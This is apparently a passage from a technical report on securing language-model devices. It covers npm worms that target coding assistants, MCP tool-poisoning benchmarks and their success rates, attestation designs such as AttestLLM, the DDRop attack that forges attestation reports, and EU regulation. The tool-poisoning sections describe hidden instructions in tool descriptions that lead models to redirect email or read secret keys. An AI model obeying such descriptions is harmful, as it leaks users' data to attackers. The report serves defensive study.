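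Counts of the packages infected in the August wave, known as ChainDrop, differ widely. Microsoft found more than 400, while *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) gives more than 800. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports the highest figure, from the security company Aikido. The installs figure in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) measures how popular the packages are. The number of infected computers is certain to be far lower, because most of those installs did not fetch a malicious version.

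On 8 July, npm began blocking packages from running scripts during installation by default. Yassin and Rapoport, of the security company Backslash, describe the August wave's use of editor and assistant settings as a way around this change. The worm had already used such settings in May, but the method matters more now that installation scripts are harder to use.

The attacks have continued. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that a Shai-Hulud variant in the Tensorlake package on 8 October looked for Claude configurations, among other things. Later that month, Trent (2026) wrote in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks had become ordinary. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, describes a related worm, SANDWORM_MODE, which infects coding assistants through a fake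 MCP server.

#### Build records and recovery

Requiring build records would have let customers reject only some of the infected packages. Microsoft found that many malicious versions in August matched no change in the project's source code, because the worm had altered and published the finished package directly. A customer who required a build record could have rejected these. But the worm could also publish through the victim's own automated release process, and those packages could carry valid build records. The October attack on LiteLLM exposed the same weakness.

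Cancelling the stolen keys before isolating the infected machine can trigger a program that wipes the user's home folder, according to an analysis by the security company Wiz cited by VentureBeat. Cross reports the same behavior in the Tensorlake variant. Tenable's advice to replace GitHub keys immediately after a suspicious installation could therefore cause this damage. It is safer to disconnect the infected computer first and then cancel the keys from a clean one.

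The worm and the two research findings differ in what changes and in how much a hash of the approved contents would help.

| | MCPoison | TrustFall | Mini Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Demonstration | Demonstration | Real attacks |
| What changes | The command in an approved entry | Nothing, since the project arrives with malicious entries | The start-up commands in an assistant's settings |
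| What the attacker needs | Write access to the shared project or the victim's files | Someone who opens and trusts the folder | One infected installation, then the keys it yields |
| Effect of tying approval to contents | Stops the attack | Helps only if someone reads each entry first | Stops the restart if approval also covers start-up commands |

The worm's known targets are programmers' computers and build systems, not devices like the clinic box. It could still reach the clinics through the company's build server.

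### Tool descriptions that mislead the model

Even if every program on a device is genuine, an attacker can make the model misuse one by hiding an instruction in a tool's description, which the model reads. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the *MCPTox* benchmark to test it, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added one tool with a poisoned description, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool it called. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm, which did not require the poisoned tool to run.

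| How the poisoned description works | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| It changes an input to a legitimate tool | The user asks for an email to a colleague, and the model sends it to the attacker | 46.7% |
| It adds a step to the task the tool claims to do | The user asks for the time, and the model first reads a secret key | 36.7% |
| It adds a step to some other task | The user asks for a new file, and the model first reads a secret key "as a security check" | 26.7% |

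Changing an input worked best, probably because the model still appears to do what the user asked. On the clinic box, a poisoned description could leave the medication look-up unchanged but make the model send each patient summary to an extra address.

The benchmark tested 16 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for 20 settings in all. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem before answering. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of tests.

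Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for the four Qwen3 models support this for reasoning but not clearly for size.

| Qwen3 model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
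| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. But the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one. The clinic company could lower its risk by turning reasoning off, though this might make the triage ratings worse.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested a similar range of older models in May. The five most capable carried out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases. Some smaller models "failed safely" because they could not follow a complicated attack, so a small model's low score does not show that it recognises such attacks.

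#### Results for newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested recent models in November and let the tools run. The attack's overall success rate was 22.9%, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 tests, and the model explicitly refused in 223 (42%), citing the poisoned description. Every model in MCPTox had a much lower refusal rate.

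The strength of the evidence varied among the 22.9% of tests counted as successes. In 64.9% of the successes the model called the attacker's tool, in another 23% the researchers confirmed contact with the attacker's server, and in 12.1% they verified that a secret had left the machine. Verified theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of all tests.

The progress comes from the models, because none of the 12 agent frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined had a deliberate defence against tool poisoning. It is also uneven, as Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the tool description as an attack in its reply but carried out the attack anyway. A clinic box that runs a small open-weight model may not benefit at all.

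Better judgement in a model also helps mainly against tool descriptions that try to persuade it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three later models. Attacks that relied on misleading wording were less effective against the later models in several tests, with the success rate in one falling from 35% to 17%. Two attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol still worked 94% and 100% of the time.

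The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven programs that use MCP. Claude Desktop refused to read sensitive files for an attacker, while Claude Code, from the same company, only partly blocked the attack.

### Locking down the tools

The clinic company controls the whole device, so it can be much stricter than the maker of a code editor. A box with two or three fixed tools may not need a configuration file that can start arbitrary programs. The company could build the tools into the inference program, which the signed manifest already covers.

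If it does use MCP, it should pin the configuration by signing the entries, the tool programs and the exact version of every package they use. Tenable recommends something similar for build servers, where a job should stop if the hash of an assistant's settings file has changed. But checking known files does not catch new ones, and the worm can create a settings file where none existed, so the box should also reject any configuration file that is missing from the manifest. The drawback of pinning is that the company has to release an update whenever a tool needs a security fix.

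Adversa AI recommends that programmers' computers use a list that only an administrator controls. In Claude Code, these managed settings override everything in a project, so one file can block the TrustFall attack in every folder the programmer opens later. An administrator can ban project tools completely or allow only certain names. Allowing names brings back the weakness behind MCPoison, because a malicious project could give its server an approved name and a different command. A complete ban is safer, and a company can supply the tools its staff need in another way. The contractor could probably change managed settings with his administrator password, so they offer little protection from him.

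Isolation limits the damage when an attack gets past these checks, as network limits do for a backdoored model. MCP servers normally run with all the user's rights, but the company could restrict the look-up program to the medication database. A malicious replacement could then do little except return a false medication list. Isolation is less effective against poisoned descriptions, because the model uses a legitimate tool with rights the tool needs for its normal work, such as an email tool's right to send email. The company can reduce this risk by hard-coding the allowed recipients in the email tool, so that no description can change them.

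Signed tool packages have the same limits as signed models. The box could reject a tool from an unknown publisher, but a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned description. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points more often through MCP than in the original versions of the same tests. It proposes an extension called AttestMCP, which would vouch for what a tool may do (capability attestation) and authenticate the messages between tools and assistants. AttestMCP could help with a remote tool, whose program the company can't hash, but it wouldn't show that the tool's description is honest.

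Someone has to review the tool descriptions, but the approval screen may not show all of the text. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how an attacker can use invisible characters to hide instructions that the model still reads. The clinic company should remove such characters, review what remains and sign that exact text. The box can then compare the signed text with the descriptions each server sends at start-up, and leave a tool off if its description differs.

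## Devices that report their own state: AttestLLM and the DDRop attack

The IT contractor can change the software that checks the clinic box's files, so attestation moves the decision to the company's server. The server withholds something the box needs, such as the key that decrypts the model, until it receives a satisfactory signed report from the box.

### One exchange, from start-up to key release

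The IETF's RATS architecture defines the roles in such an exchange and leaves the hardware and message format to the designer. The box is the *attester*, a *verifier* checks its report, and a *relying party* acts on the result. The clinic company could run the verifier and the relying party on one server. Before shipping a box, the company encrypts the model, records the box's public key and gives the verifier the approved hashes from its signed manifest.

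The exchange then takes five steps.

1. The box starts. A program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, which hashes the operating system, which hashes the inference program, the encrypted weights, the prompt template, the tool configuration and the guideline index. Each stage does this before it starts or opens the next.
2. The box asks for the model key. The verifier replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
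3. A security chip in the box signs the nonce together with the hashes. Its signing key never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with the approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key and the box loads the model. If anything differs, the server refuses and the weights stay encrypted.

An altered operating system can't hide its own hash, because the bootloader recorded it first. Security chips usually protect such records by keeping a running value *r*. For each new measurement *m*, the chip replaces *r* with

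*r*′ = hash(*r*, *m*)

Software can add measurements but can't remove one without restarting the machine. The model's hash is less secure because, as Oesch and colleagues write, a hash from an untrusted application "proves little".

The nonce stops the contractor from saving a good report, altering the box and sending the old report later. He could still try to pass the nonce to an untouched box and send back that box's report. To prevent this, the server should encrypt the model key so that only the box and software the report describes can decrypt it.

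A start-up report does not cover later changes to the weights in memory, so the company would have to ask for new reports while the box runs. The IETF also describes a protected timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh results. Such a timer could have helped against the kind of malware Makris described for Unitree's robots, which would stop a robot from installing new firmware.

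Refusing the key can also do harm. If the clinic's internet connection fails, even a box that nobody has tampered with can't get the key. The company could let boxes keep the key for three days after a good report, but a stolen box could then keep it for just as long. Oesch and colleagues warn that cutting off a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. A triage assistant is easier to do without, as long as the clinic keeps a paper protocol and the screen clearly shows that the assistant is off.

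### The accelerator needs its own report

Suppose a device has a separate graphics card. The main processor hashes the weights and sends them to the card, which has its own firmware and memory. If someone has altered the card's firmware so that it changes one layer of the model when the weights arrive, every hash in the report still matches, because the processor measured the files it read and the programs it started, and none of those changed.

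The IETF calls a machine like this a composite device. Its example is a large network router, in which each slot produces evidence about itself and a main slot collects it all and sends it to the verifier. The clinic box would work the same way if the graphics card had its own signing key and measured its own firmware. The main processor would pass the nonce to the card and send the card's report along with its own. The verifier would also have to confirm that the card belongs to that box, since the contractor could otherwise attach a report from a genuine card somewhere else.

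Oesch and colleagues add that the link between the two parts needs protection, because a trusted environment can't protect weights after it sends them over an exposed connection. Cheap accelerators may have no signing key, in which case the report leaves out the hardware that does most of the model's arithmetic.

### AttestLLM: checking a few layers at a time

A different design, *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), puts the verifier inside the device and keeps checking while the model runs. It is meant to stop resellers and others in the supply chain from replacing the language model that the manufacturer installed.

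Running a model inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) helps protect it, but on Arm devices the TEE typically has only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, so AttestLLM leaves the model outside. It enlarges the protected area with a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and divides up the machine's resources, and copies in a few layers of the model at a time for inspection.

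The manufacturer first hides a mark in every layer. It runs 64 secret sentences through the model and records the numbers that enter each layer. A secret table *P* turns the layer's output into a short string of bits. The manufacturer then adjusts the layer's weights from *M* to *M*′, and *P* along with them, to minimise

|*P*(*M*′(*A*)) − *B*| + *α* ‖*M*′ − *M*‖²

where *A* is the recorded input and *B* is the signature chosen for the device. The first term makes the bits match the signature, and the second keeps the weights close to the originals so that the model still works well. The marks average 20 bits per layer. Compression disturbs them, so the manufacturer makes a second round of adjustments afterwards.

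A timer in the device's TEE starts a check after every 100 tokens of output. The TEE randomly picks two to six layers, with the number depending on the model, then feeds in the recorded inputs and reads the marks. If a single bit is wrong, the device resets.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 with 15 billion. They ran the checks on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory, running Android 13. Only marked models passed, and they passed every time. The average overhead was modest.

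| | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time per token | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Extra energy per token | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Extra time if the whole model runs inside the TEE | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Average loss of accuracy from the marks | 0.09% | 0.15% |

#### Replacing some or all of the layers

Zhang and colleagues imitated a replaced model by retraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on toxic conversations. Every layer they changed failed the check, both when they changed four of the model's 32 layers and when they changed all of them.

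A check that samples only a few layers can still miss the altered ones. If the model has *L* layers, the attacker changes *t* of them and the TEE samples *k*, the chance of passing *n* checks is

[C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]^*n*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For this Llama model *k* is 4.

| Layers altered | Passes one check | Passes ten checks |
|---|---|---|
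| All 32 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 26% |

The one-layer case matters because a ROME edit can change a single layer. A triage answer of about 100 tokens gets one check, so an altered answer would reach the nurse seven times out of eight. The check would catch the edit after eight answers on average.

That assumes the edit disturbs the mark at all. Even after Zhang and colleagues retrained every layer, about 85% of the bits still matched, and the model failed only because the check requires every bit to match. An edit that affects answers about chest pain and little else might barely change a layer's output on the secret sentences. A hash of each copied layer would catch any change, and the TEE already has access to the layer. The paper does not compare its marks with this simpler method.

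#### Forgery and bypass

Zhang and colleagues conclude, more from argument than from experiment, that forgery would take too many resources. A forger would need the secret table and signature, which the device stores encrypted, and would have to find the layers that AttestLLM has shuffled in memory.

AttestLLM also considers an attacker who stops answering the TEE, in which case the timer halts the model. Another attacker might run a bad model and show the TEE the good one. To prevent this, the hypervisor tracks which memory the running model uses and blocks the model if that memory changes, which would probably stop a ROME edit in memory too. But the paper reports no test of either bypass, and the defence relies on information from the operating system, which the threat model assumes is trustworthy. The threat model therefore covers a reseller who can only swap files, but not the contractor,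 who controls the operating system.

AttestLLM needs no network, so a similar check could work on an offline laptop like Aletheia's if its processor had a suitable protected area. However, device-specific marks give every device a different weights file, so the clinic company would have to prepare and sign one for each box. The method also treats any model the manufacturer didn't approve as an attack. That is reasonable for a medical device, but the owner of a phone might want to install another model.

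### Why encrypted memory can be out of date

Both kinds of attestation depend on memory that an attacker can't alter. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this on servers by encrypting the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Someone who reads the memory chips directly sees only scrambled data. Both technologies are meant to keep out even the person who runs the server.

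But encryption doesn't show that the data is current. Suppose the processor writes 7 to a memory location and later writes 9 to the same place. If the second write never arrives, the encrypted 7 is still there and decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. The memory lacks *freshness*, the guarantee that every read returns the latest value written.

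Adding a check value does not solve the problem. The processor could store a keyed hash with each piece of data:

tag = MAC(*K*, address, data)

This exposes invented data, because only the processor knows the key *K*. It doesn't expose the old 7, which still has its genuine tag. The processor needs to include a count *n* of the writes to that address:

tag = MAC(*K*, address, *n*, data)

It then has to keep *n* where the attacker can't reset it to an earlier value, just as a robot needs a version counter that can only increase. With 64 GB of memory in 64-byte blocks, this would take about a billion counters, too many to keep on the processor. A Merkle tree reduces them to one value on the chip, but a tree with eight branches at each node would need ten levels, and in the worst case the processor would have to check all ten on a single read. According to The Hacker News, designs for cloud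 servers leave freshness out so that they can cover large amounts of memory.

### DDRop

DDRop exploits that omission with a small circuit board, called an interposer, that fits between the processor and a memory module. The interposer makes the module reject a chosen write and blocks the error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The attack affects Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory module.

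The attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues did the most damage on Intel TDX. TDX keeps an encrypted map of the memory that each virtual machine may use, and trusted firmware blanks each new page of the map before use. The attacker prepares data in memory that will decrypt into false map entries, then drops the writes that would blank it, so the old data stays in place. The attacker's own virtual machine can then access any part of the server's memory.

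From there the attacker can forge a report. When a virtual machine starts, TDX records a hash of it, called the launch measurement. The attacker starts a backdoored virtual machine and overwrites its measurement with that of an approved one. When a remote customer asks for attestation, the processor signs the false measurement with its genuine key.

In the clinic company's exchange, the verifier would then receive a correct nonce, a valid signature and an approved hash, so it would send the model key to an altered machine. Improving the verifier's comparison would not help, because the hash was already false when the report was signed.

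TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks does not prevent this forgery, but it does stop the attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues used to read another virtual machine's memory. In the default mode, each attempt to turn on that machine's debugging feature had a 50% chance of success. Once it was on, they could copy the machine's memory and restore the original data, and the machine's attestation report did not change. They demonstrated forged reports only on TDX, not on AMD's SEV-SNP.

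The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker must visit the machine once, for a few minutes, to install the board, and must also control the BIOS and either the operating system or the hypervisor. These conditions are hard to meet in a guarded data centre, but the clinic's contractor already has an administrator password and a reason to open the case.

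### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

DDRop followed three similar attacks in the autumn of 2025. In two of them, the attacker only read the traffic between processor and memory. These memory systems encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values and use it to work out secrets.

| Attack | Memory | What the board does | Equipment | Main result |
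|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Listens | About $1,000 | Steals an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Under $50 | Reads and changes SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Listens | Second-hand laboratory equipment | Steals keys on Intel and AMD servers |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 | Forges the measurement in a TDX report |

The prices of the first two come from Keysight (2025). KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says the attack leaves no trace. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that, like DDRop, requires control of the operating system kernel.

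A stolen attestation key is in one way worse than DDRop's forgery, because it lets an attacker sign a report for software that never ran inside the protected hardware. DDRop's false report still has to come from the machine with the board in it. SecurityWeek reports that the keys from TEE.fail can also help an attacker compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. So a GPU's own report may not be independent evidence if the main processor is compromised.

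Wilke had already described this weakness in a dissertation on encrypted memory. An attacker needs brief access to the memory modules and can then forge SEV-SNP reports.

### The replies of Intel and AMD

De Meulemeester and colleagues told AMD and Intel about DDRop before publishing it. When Battering RAM appeared in 2025, both companies said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. By that standard, DDRop is also out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its notice on TEE.fail, gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, from the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable to Xeon 6.

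This is consistent with their technical documents but hard to reconcile with the purpose of the products. Cloud customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. A customer who reads "protected from the provider" would not expect an exception for physical attacks by the provider.

AMD does sometimes fix problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that required physical access, and the company still released firmware updates for it. Missing freshness is probably much harder to fix with firmware updates, because the memory hardware would have to keep track of every write.

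The physical-access argument also does not apply to every forged report, because *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that uses only software. A malicious hypervisor misdirects the processor's set-up of its memory protections, so they stay uninitialised while the start-up checks pass. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

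### Attestation on a machine the attacker holds

A company with its own locked server room has other ways to know what its machines are running. The clinic company doesn't, so it has more reason to want attestation. But attestation is also less reliable for the clinic company, because a thief, a reseller or a contractor can open its boxes, and the hardware behind the report is designed on the assumption that nobody will.

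The IETF acknowledges in its architecture that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its owner's premises but distrust the same model elsewhere. This is little help to a company whose business is placing devices on customers' premises.

The argument is strong against anyone who relies on attestation to keep a secret from the device's owner. It is weaker for tampering, because the clinic wants correct triage ratings as much as the company does. In the cloud, the party with the hardware is the suspect, but in a clinic the suspects are mostly outsiders and a few insiders, many of whom will have only software access. The hardware assumptions behind attestation would still hold against malware, or against a contractor who edits files but doesn't open the case.

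#### The cost of each device

The parts cost $159 per machine, and the next attacker can skip the development work by using the published designs. At that rate, altering 200 clinic boxes would take $31,800 in parts and 200 visits. Attacking the company's build server would be far less work.

Theft is much cheaper, because one visit is enough if every box holds the same model. Suppose each of the 200 boxes has an independent 1% chance of a successful physical attack during its life. The chance that at least one falls is

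1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

A secret that all the boxes share will therefore probably leak, but the expected number of tampered boxes is only two. This hardware weakness makes attestation a poor way to guard the weights, but attestation is still useful for limiting tampering.

#### Server chips and phone chips

De Meulemeester and colleagues write that owners of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop. Those devices don't use the three technologies it attacks. Most phones also have memory soldered close to the processor, which leaves no slot for a board.

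This doesn't show that phones resist physical attack better in general. Arm TrustZone, the most common TEE on phones, isolates protected memory mainly by controlling access to it and does not by itself encrypt it. An attacker who tapped the memory might therefore have less to overcome than on a server. An attacker could also disturb the chip's power supply, as in the attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. AttestLLM's experiments included no physical attacks.

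DDRop applies directly to a clinic box that uses a recent Xeon server processor with TDX and removable DDR5 modules. A small Arm box is not vulnerable to that attack, but the company would have to ask its chip supplier which physical attacks the chip has withstood in tests.

Some makers of chips for embedded devices now design against physical attack. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its Versal Gen 2 silicon. But AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP on its servers, so buyers can't infer one product's resistance from another's, even when both have the same maker.

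#### Keeping the damage to one unit

The company can't guarantee that no box will be compromised, but it can limit what an attacker gains from one. If each box has its own attestation key, the company can register the keys at the factory and have the verifier trust only those 200 boxes instead of every chip from a certain maker. The IETF suggests narrowing trust in this way because of physical attacks. If someone steals a box, the company removes its key from the list and the other 199 boxes keep working.

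Separate keys also make some forgeries detectable. If a thief copies a box's key and uses it on another machine while the original is still running, the verifier may receive two sets of reports for the same box. A DDRop attack would not produce these duplicates, because the report comes from the right machine.

Revocation can stop future keys and updates, but it can't recall weights that someone has already copied, as Oesch and colleagues note.

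## What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires of device makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It restricts companies' ability to save money by leaving out signatures, rollback protection and attestation, omissions that few customers would notice. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Makers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and they must meet the other requirements from 11 December 2027.

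Reporting began on schedule, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. The guidance the European Commission published on 27 July 2026 left both deadlines unchanged. It isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Products the Act covers

The Act covers phones, warehouse robots, back-office servers and software that customers run on their own equipment, if a company supplies them commercially. It generally doesn't cover software that runs on the seller's computers and that customers only access, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A language model can therefore be covered when it runs on a customer's device but not when it runs in a data centre.

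Some products are exempt because other EU laws cover their security. Cars, for example, must meet the cybersecurity and software-update requirements in vehicle-approval rules. Medical devices are also exempt, and the clinic box is probably one, because its maker intends it to help assess individual patients. Medical-device law requires the company to manage risks and set IT security requirements for the box. The EU has had guidance on this since December 2019.

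The exemption depends on the purpose the company gives the box. If the company sold the same hardware and software to veterinary practices to rate how urgently animals need care, the Cyber Resilience Act would apply in full, because EU medical-device law covers only devices for people. The Act would also apply to the server inside the clinic box if another company sells that server as a general-purpose product.

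### Duties that bear on tampering

| Duty under the Act | What it means for the veterinary box |
|---|---|
| Protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration | Guard the weights, prompt template, tool configuration and document index against unauthorised changes |
| Sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities | Install all available security patches before each sale |
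| Ship with secure default settings | Turn on protections such as the IOMMU at the factory |
| Distribute security updates securely and promptly | Make sure that nobody can forge an update |
| Handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period | Keep fixing flaws for at least five years, unless customers will use the box for less time |
| Keep a list of software components | Record at least the main components and give the list to authorities on request |

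The support period has to reflect how long customers can expect to use the product, so a device built to last eight years needs support for longer than the five-year minimum.

The Act requires the maker to assess the risks and choose measures that address them, but doesn't prescribe signatures, secure boot or attestation. Orrick reports that the maker may not use cost or its own appetite for risk as the standard. Unitree's forgeable update packages would almost certainly fail to meet this requirement. A maker could more easily justify leaving out protection against DDRop, since an attacker would have to open the case and fit a circuit board.

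Makers of most products may assess their own compliance, but stricter procedures apply to certain products, such as smart door locks and baby monitors. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not recognised any technical standard that makers could follow to be presumed compliant, so the veterinary company would have to rely on its own risk assessment.

The Act applies to each unit of hardware separately. If the company designed the box in 2026 and sells another unit in January 2028, that unit has to comply. The box may not need a redesign if its existing protections already deal with the risks.

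The Act probably covers some of the maker's own servers but not others. A server that releases the model key after checking a device's attestation is probably part of the product, because the device can't work without it. But the Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarises it, excludes build pipelines and the servers that distribute security updates. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM got in through its build pipeline. The maker still has to deliver updates securely, but the product requirements apply to the build server only indirectly.

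### Reporting exploited flaws

Once a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send them a fuller notification. After a fix becomes available, it has 14 days to deliver a final report. The first two deadlines are the same for a severe incident, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The maker submits these reports to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform.

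The reporting period starts when an initial assessment makes the maker reasonably certain that it has a reportable problem. The reporting platform doesn't record that moment for an exploited flaw, so the maker needs its own records to show that it reported on time. The reporting duties also cover products sold before December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

A researcher's demonstration doesn't count as active exploitation, so Laflamme's attacks on two of Unitree's robots would not have triggered the 24-hour deadline. A maker still has to fix such flaws once the full requirements apply. If intruders used the veterinary company's build server to ship malware, the company would have to report a severe incident. A contractor who edits a template with a password the practice gave him is a harder case, because he may not have exploited any vulnerability.

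### Are weights, templates and tool configurations components?

The Act defines a component as hardware or software, and software as computer code. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as instructions that either run directly on a processor or are written in a programming language.

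A prompt template fits this description quite well because it is a small program, but weights fit it badly because they are numbers that a program uses. A tool configuration is in between, since it is mostly settings but includes commands that the computer will run. Certifico's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reproduces the Commission's frequently asked questions from January 2026, and their contents list has no entry on AI models.

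A reasonable argument for including the weights is that the draft guidance treats software as part of a product if the product needs it to perform its intended functions, and a triage box can't do triage without its model. But this doesn't show that weights, which are numbers, count as code, so a company could list its Python packages, leave out the base model and claim to have followed the Act.

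The uncertainty matters less for protection on the device, because the integrity duty covers data and configuration as well as programs. The veterinary company has to protect all three files whether or not they are components. If they are not, the main information missing would be where the model came from, and the company can still provide it by listing the base model and adapter.

#### Checking a free base model

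A company that builds other people's components into its product must take reasonable care in choosing them. The Act's preamble suggests four checks:

- whether the component carries the CE mark, a maker's declaration that it meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

The first three checks would probably reveal nothing about a backdoor in a free open-weight model. Such a model may have no CE mark and no history of security updates, and a vulnerability database lists only flaws that somebody has found. The veterinary company would have to rely on tests, preferably run on the box itself, because a backdoor like Weight2Shell can stay hidden on other hardware.

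The company also can't count on the model's publisher to share its legal duties. The Act doesn't treat free open-source software as being on the market if its publisher doesn't monetise it, and a hub that only hosts the software isn't responsible either. It is unclear whether every open-weight model qualifies as open source, because the Act's definition requires openly shared source code and many publishers release the weights without the training code.

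### Who is responsible after someone changes the model

The veterinary company is the manufacturer of the box, even though others made the server and the base model. Suppose a reseller buys some of the boxes, replaces the model with one for farm animals and resells them. If the original risk assessment didn't foresee this change and the boxes may no longer meet the requirements, the change is a *substantial modification* and the reseller becomes the manufacturer. If the change doesn't affect the security of the whole box, the reseller's duties as manufacturer cover only the parts it changed.

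The company's own updates can also be substantial modifications, which require it to assess the product again. A security fix doesn't count if it lowers the risk without changing the box's purpose. An update that lets the assistant order drugs probably would count, because new features give attackers more to exploit.

A retrained model is harder to classify because its answers may change in ways nobody has fully tested, even if its purpose and program code stay the same. The company would have a stronger case for treating the new model as a routine update if its original risk assessment described the retraining and the tests each new model must pass.

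### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate cybersecurity requirement only for AI systems the law classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must also deal with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements cover attacks on models more specifically than the Cyber Resilience Act's general wording does.

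Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices.

The clinic box could belong to both groups. It is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the AI Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Under the July amendment, such a system follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the provision on starting dates has no rule for systems in both groups. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies, so the company should plan for December 2027.

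If a high-risk system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the law also treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. Software on school tablets that watches for cheating in exams could use this route. Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the clinic box's maker would have to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 in the medical-device assessment instead. The veterinary box probably doesn't need this route, because rating animals is not a listed high-risk use.

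The two laws also treat old designs differently. Under the AI Act, a company that sold at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such exemption for hardware.

The July amendment moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery, including many industrial robots, into machinery law. The Commission has to write matching rules that apply by 2 August 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act will bind a warehouse robot's maker directly from December 2027, but Article 15 won't.

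### The United States leaves the choice to each agency

In US government purchasing, a security attestation is a supplier's signed statement about how it develops software, not a device's report about itself. A Biden administration policy required all federal agencies to obtain one before using certain software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

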